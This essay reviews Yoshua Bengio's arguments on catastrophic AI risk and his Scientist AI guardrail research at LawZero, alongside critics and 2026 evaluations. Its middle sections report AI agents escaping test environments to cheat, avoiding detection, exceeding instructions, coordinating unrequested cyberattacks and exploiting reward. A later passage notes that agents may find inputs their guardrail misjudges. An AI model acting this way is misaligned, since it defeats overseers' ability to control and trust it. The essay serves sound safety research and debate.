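Mitchell objected to scenarios like the climate virus, arguing that a machine smarter than people in every way would have enough common sense to know that they didn't want to be killed. This weakens Bengio's example, in which the trouble starts with unclear instructions. His reply in the FAQ relies on a different mechanism, in which an AI may understand what people want and still not do it, because training rewards it for pleasing human raters, which it can also do by deceiving them.

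Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a three-point swing against it, which gave LeCun and Mitchell the win under the rules, although nearly two thirds of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark. Munk Debates (2023) presented the swing as 3% of the audience changing their opinions, but people who moved in opposite directions cancel out in a net swing.

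Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Bengio thinks that with stakes this high, people who see nothing to worry about need very strong evidence. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell is too much to risk. Bengio replies that the chance isn't tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5%. He admits that such figures are expert intuition and can't settle policy alone, but they are enough to rebut the comparison with Pascal, which works only if the probability is close to zero.

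### The evidence by late 2026

When Bengio wrote the post, his example of an AI agent was AutoGPT. By September 2026, he was trying to explain real incidents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes agents that broke out of their test environments to cheat, tried to avoid detection, and worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

He traces this to the way companies train the models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, and are then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for solving problems, completing tasks and winning the approval of raters. He had argued in 2023 that staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal. He now adds that imitation may strengthen these tendencies, because self-preservation is everywhere in human writing. He had also warned in 2023 against designing a survival instinct into AI;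 if he is right, one could appear without anyone designing it. He presents all this as hypotheses, and says that he uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for behaviour, without implying anything about consciousness.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, adds that if a monitor misses some violations, training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever that earns more reward on average than obeying it. A company makes the same calculation when it pollutes and budgets for the fine.

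Mitchell, by contrast, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, which reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off their cybersecurity filters. It found actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, and no evidence that anyone was harmed. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, points out that the companies have billions of dollars at stake in stopping this behaviour and still can't.

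The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, also blames training that chases imperfect measures of success. He proposes confining models to clearly defined tasks with measures that are harder to game. He and Mitchell both dislike the rogue-AI framing, but their explanation is close to Bengio's account of letter and spirit. Whether the behaviour is called rogue or badly specified matters little for claim 2, because in both cases the training did not guarantee that the system would stay within its limits.

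Evidence now supports the middle of the 2023 argument. Companies have built capable agents that pursue goals, and those agents sometimes get around their instructions when that is useful. The evidence for wireheading is weaker. Agents often cheat to score well, but that is much less extreme than seizing control of the reward and defending it against people. Hypothesis 2 has partial support, because AI now beats most people at many intellectual tasks but still fails at some that people find easy.

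The step from misbehaviour to catastrophe remains untested, and the best outside assessment suggests that current systems are too weak for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July 2026 models was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing.

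If the risk is low only because the models are weak, it should grow as they improve, unless alignment improves too. Bengio argued in 2024 that an AI matching the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and might go from human level to superintelligence within months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at a related danger, AI that speeds up AI research. It again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

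## What happened to the March 2023 research plan after he changed his mind?

Bengio kept the design but changed its purpose. On 7 May 2023, less than seven weeks after the March plan, he published *AI Scientists*, a post about AI that would explain the world without acting in it. The post cites the March plan as pointing "in the same direction". He and Hu had wanted in March to fix language models' errors, but by May he wanted AI that would be useful without agency, so that people could benefit from it before anyone had solved the alignment problem.

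Bengio modeled the system on an ideal scientist, who looks for theories that fit the observations and keeps several when the data don't show which is right. In the original version of the post, he admitted that such a system could not wash the dishes. But it could help people work out how diseases develop or which materials would capture carbon dioxide, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

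### Old parts, new purpose

One network would generate theories in proportion to their probability given the data, P(theory | data). It takes the place of the world model, in the form Bengio had described to Craig Smith, with many theories instead of one. A second network, the inference machine, would answer questions by estimating P(answer | question, data), the average of the answers that all the theories give, weighted by each theory's probability. Bengio still expected the design to reduce invented facts and mistakes in multi-step reasoning, which were aims of the March plan.

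The March plan had reserved scaling for the inference machine, but in May Bengio gave it a larger role. He wrote that larger networks and longer training were guaranteed to bring the system closer to the ideal Bayesian answers. The guarantee holds only in principle, because nobody knows how large a network or how much training would be enough.

Bengio has since rewritten parts of the post. In the original, an AI Scientist both built theories and answered questions, and he considered this safe as long as people took the actions. In the current version, the AI Scientist only generates theories. He calls the network that answers questions the "AI Agent", because somebody can ask it how to achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. If the question also includes sensor readings, the network can direct a series of actions. The original post had already separated knowledge from inference, and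 the current version uses that separation to distinguish the safest kind of AI from a kind that could become dangerous.

### A limit on harm

The current version of the post also adds a section on quantitative safety guarantees. Companies usually test an AI system on a finite number of questions, which tells them little about the questions they didn't try. Bengio proposes checking every action before the system carries it out. The system estimates the probability that the action will cause major harm and rejects it if the estimate is above a limit set by people.

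Suppose three theories fit the data, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. They put the chance of major harm from some action at 0, 0.01 and 0.5. The weighted average is

0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0108

or just over 1%. With a limit of 0.001, the system blocks the action. A system that trusts only the likeliest theory sees no danger at all and goes ahead. Bengio's complaint about current training methods is that they may produce networks that implicitly rely on a single theory in this way.

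It is unclear when Bengio added this passage, so it isn't evidence of what he thought in May 2023. The general idea is older. In the March plan he had called for a system that could estimate its own uncertainty, and in the original May post he recommended Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI unsure of what people want should act cautiously. But the rule with a numerical limit is better dated to February 2024, when he published a version of it in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

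That version instead searches for any single theory for which the probability that the theory is true *and* the action causes harm exceeds the limit. In the example, the third theory gives 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the system again blocks the action. Bengio compares this to a worst-case scenario that pops into someone's head and makes them hesitate. With the same limit, though, this test is more lenient than the other. If twenty theories each contribute 0.0008, none exceeds the limit, but together they amount to a 1.6% risk. The search is attractive because a network can learn to look for dangerous theories directly. Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple hopes to go further and have a network prove that no such theory exists.

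Bengio considers a missing theory the most serious danger. If the third theory in the example is missing, the average falls to about 0.0008, which is under the limit, so the action goes ahead. Sampling from the network won't reveal the gap, because it almost never generates a theory to which it assigns a very low probability. He suggests using a more exploratory network to propose theories, and making sure that the system includes every theory in the scientific literature. It should then predict any harm that a person could have predicted from a known theory that fits the data. This would be valuable, but it protects least against dangers that nobody has thought of, and a superhuman AI might well create some.

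In the 2024 post, Bengio also moved the March idea that knowledge should be compact into the starting probabilities given to theories. The network itself can be as large as resources allow. A theory that takes L bits to write down starts with a weight proportional to 2<sup>−L</sup>, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts 1,024 times less likely.

### Testing the inference machine

Meanwhile, Hu and Bengio had tried out part of the March plan on language models. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, October 2023) treats reasoning as a missing piece between a question and its answer. In one example, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and a good middle sentence is "She ate a mouse". A language model can easily score the complete story, but it writes from left to right, so it struggles to produce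 middles that suit a given ending.

The researchers trained a copy of the model as a GFlowNet, so that it would produce each middle with a probability proportional to the original model's score for the whole story. The original model supplied the knowledge, and the copy served as the inference machine. This is close to the March scheme, except that both halves began as the same large network.

In the most striking experiment, a model with six billion parameters had to solve addition and subtraction problems. It had a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so it needed to plan its steps. The researchers gave it 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers only, all with three or four numbers. They then tested it on new problems, including longer ones:

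| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward-maximising reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

The model that maximised reward learned to write strings that scored well but were not valid calculator commands. The GFlowNet, which had to match the whole range of good solutions, did not converge on outputs that exploited a flaw in the scoring. This supports the March argument for sampling in proportion to the score.

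When the task was to tell whether film reviews stated facts or opinions, the GFlowNet beat ordinary fine-tuning with ten labelled examples (71.4% to 64.3%) but lost with fifty (87.7% to 89.7%). Hu and colleagues say their method improves inference but not the knowledge in the model, so it does nothing about hallucination. It also doesn't help with learning a good world model, the hardest part of the March plan. The paper is mainly about better reasoning and mentions safety only briefly, for instance when it describes the method as a possible defence against models that exploit their reward. Two months after his August post on catastrophic risks, Bengio was still publishing work on making AI more capable.

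### LawZero and the 2026 theory

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues set out the full design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* Their Scientist AI would combine a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that answers questions. The March plan had the same two parts, with the same names. Scientist AI would have no goals, and people could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do.

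The same year, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. In September Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio had estimated that a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions, and a full-scale model trained from scratch billions.

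*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out LawZero's mathematical case. The system it describes first relabels its training data, turning most text into a record that somebody said something, for example that the Flat Earth Society made a claim in 2025. It reserves a separate factual form for measurements, proofs and the results of running programs. To explain why someone made a claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true. People can then ask questions in the factual form and get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of what a person would say.

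This depends on whether the factual form carries over from mathematics and code to subjects such as psychology and politics, where verified facts are scarce. If it doesn't, Bengio expects the system to give uncertain answers, which would be a fairly safe way to fail. He and his colleagues treat successful transfer as an assumption that needs testing.

A network called the Predictor then gives the probability that a statement is true. It can answer immediately, like System 1, or more slowly, like System 2, with the help of an Explainer, which generates statements that might be relevant. For a mathematical conjecture, these could be the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor evaluates each statement and averages over several such explanations. The Explainer is the part of the design that most clearly derives from amortized inference, because it learns during training which explanations are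 worth considering.

Training must not reward a prediction for anything that happens after the prediction is released. Earlier researchers had worried about an "oracle" AI trained by rewarding it when its predictions came true. Such a system might lie to get more computing power, or even try to kill everyone because an empty world is easier to predict. Bengio's Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would not reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

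The guardrail now compares releasing an answer with withholding it. If withholding leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm and releasing raises it to 1 in 100, the guardrail can refuse because the odds go up about tenfold. This assumes that withholding is the safer choice, but a medical system that withholds a warning can also do harm.

The safety theorem concerns harms that are too difficult to cause by chance. To bring one about, a Predictor would have to understate the danger again and again, in a coordinated way, whenever the guardrail consulted it. The theorem states that

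chance of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows easily from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because few patterns of error are coordinated in the right way, and that C is modest because nothing in training favours those patterns. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a real network. Training is meant to find competent networks, which are extremely rare at the start, and it is an open question whether it would also find dangerous ones.

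The theorem doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The relabelling step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore seems right to treat Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### From tool to agent

The plan no longer excludes agents. In an 80,000 Hours interview published on 7 May 2026, three years after the AI Scientist post, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that he had overemphasized AI without agency in his presentations. LawZero's first product would be a guardrail for the agents that companies already sell. After that, he wants to turn the same predictor into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal.

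Critics had raised this possibility as an objection in May 2023. A short program can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. AutoGPT was already doing this with language models. Bengio accepted the point when he renamed the question-answering network the "AI Agent", and he has now made it part of the plan.

Bengio thinks the way the agent is trained can keep it safe. An agent trained separately from its guardrail might discover cases that the guardrail gets wrong, much as users discover prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. In his design, a single neural network would both choose actions and estimate harm, and training would keep it from favouring actions where its harm estimates are unreliable. He told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent. The theorem published two months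 later covers only the Predictor, so the argument that the agent would be safe is much less developed.

GFlowNets now have a smaller role. The method Bengio described to Wiblin uses gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, with a new training target. Bengio and colleagues allow any training objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, and they cite a 2022 GFlowNet study as an early implementation. The plan also no longer has a separate world model. One network now holds the knowledge and answers the questions, an arrangement that Bengio and Hu had criticised in language models. The plan still separates the Explainer, which proposes reasons, from the Predictor, which evaluates them. The new training target has to protect against bad theories, as a small, separate world model was supposed to do.

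Another long-standing objection is that agents will outcompete tools. In a comment on 80000_Hours' summary of the interview, a reader called Linch compared an army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim with an army whose AI holds the gun, which has an obvious advantage. Bengio's planned agent is meant to overcome the disadvantage of tools, but Linch doubted that it could match its rivals without direct reinforcement learning. Bengio says it could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He even expects it to be more capable than current models, because a system that understands causes should cope better when circumstances change.

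Wiblin asked why the companies were not investing in the idea if that were true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but only experiments can show whether he is right about capability. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which is much cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantee. Bengio's team found that the test scores of most open models fall after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had tuned them to the tests. A lower score would therefore not prove that Scientist AI training had made a model less capable.

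Even a safe and capable Scientist AI would not stop others from building something dangerous. Bengio acknowledged this in the original post and called it a political problem. Michael Dickens, replying to Linch, predicted that many people would ask a Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without ever asking whether their plans were safe. The guardrail could block such requests, but Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He wants countries to agree by treaty to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate one another. He also argues that governments could much more easily demand safety from everyone once someone had shown that a safe system can compete.
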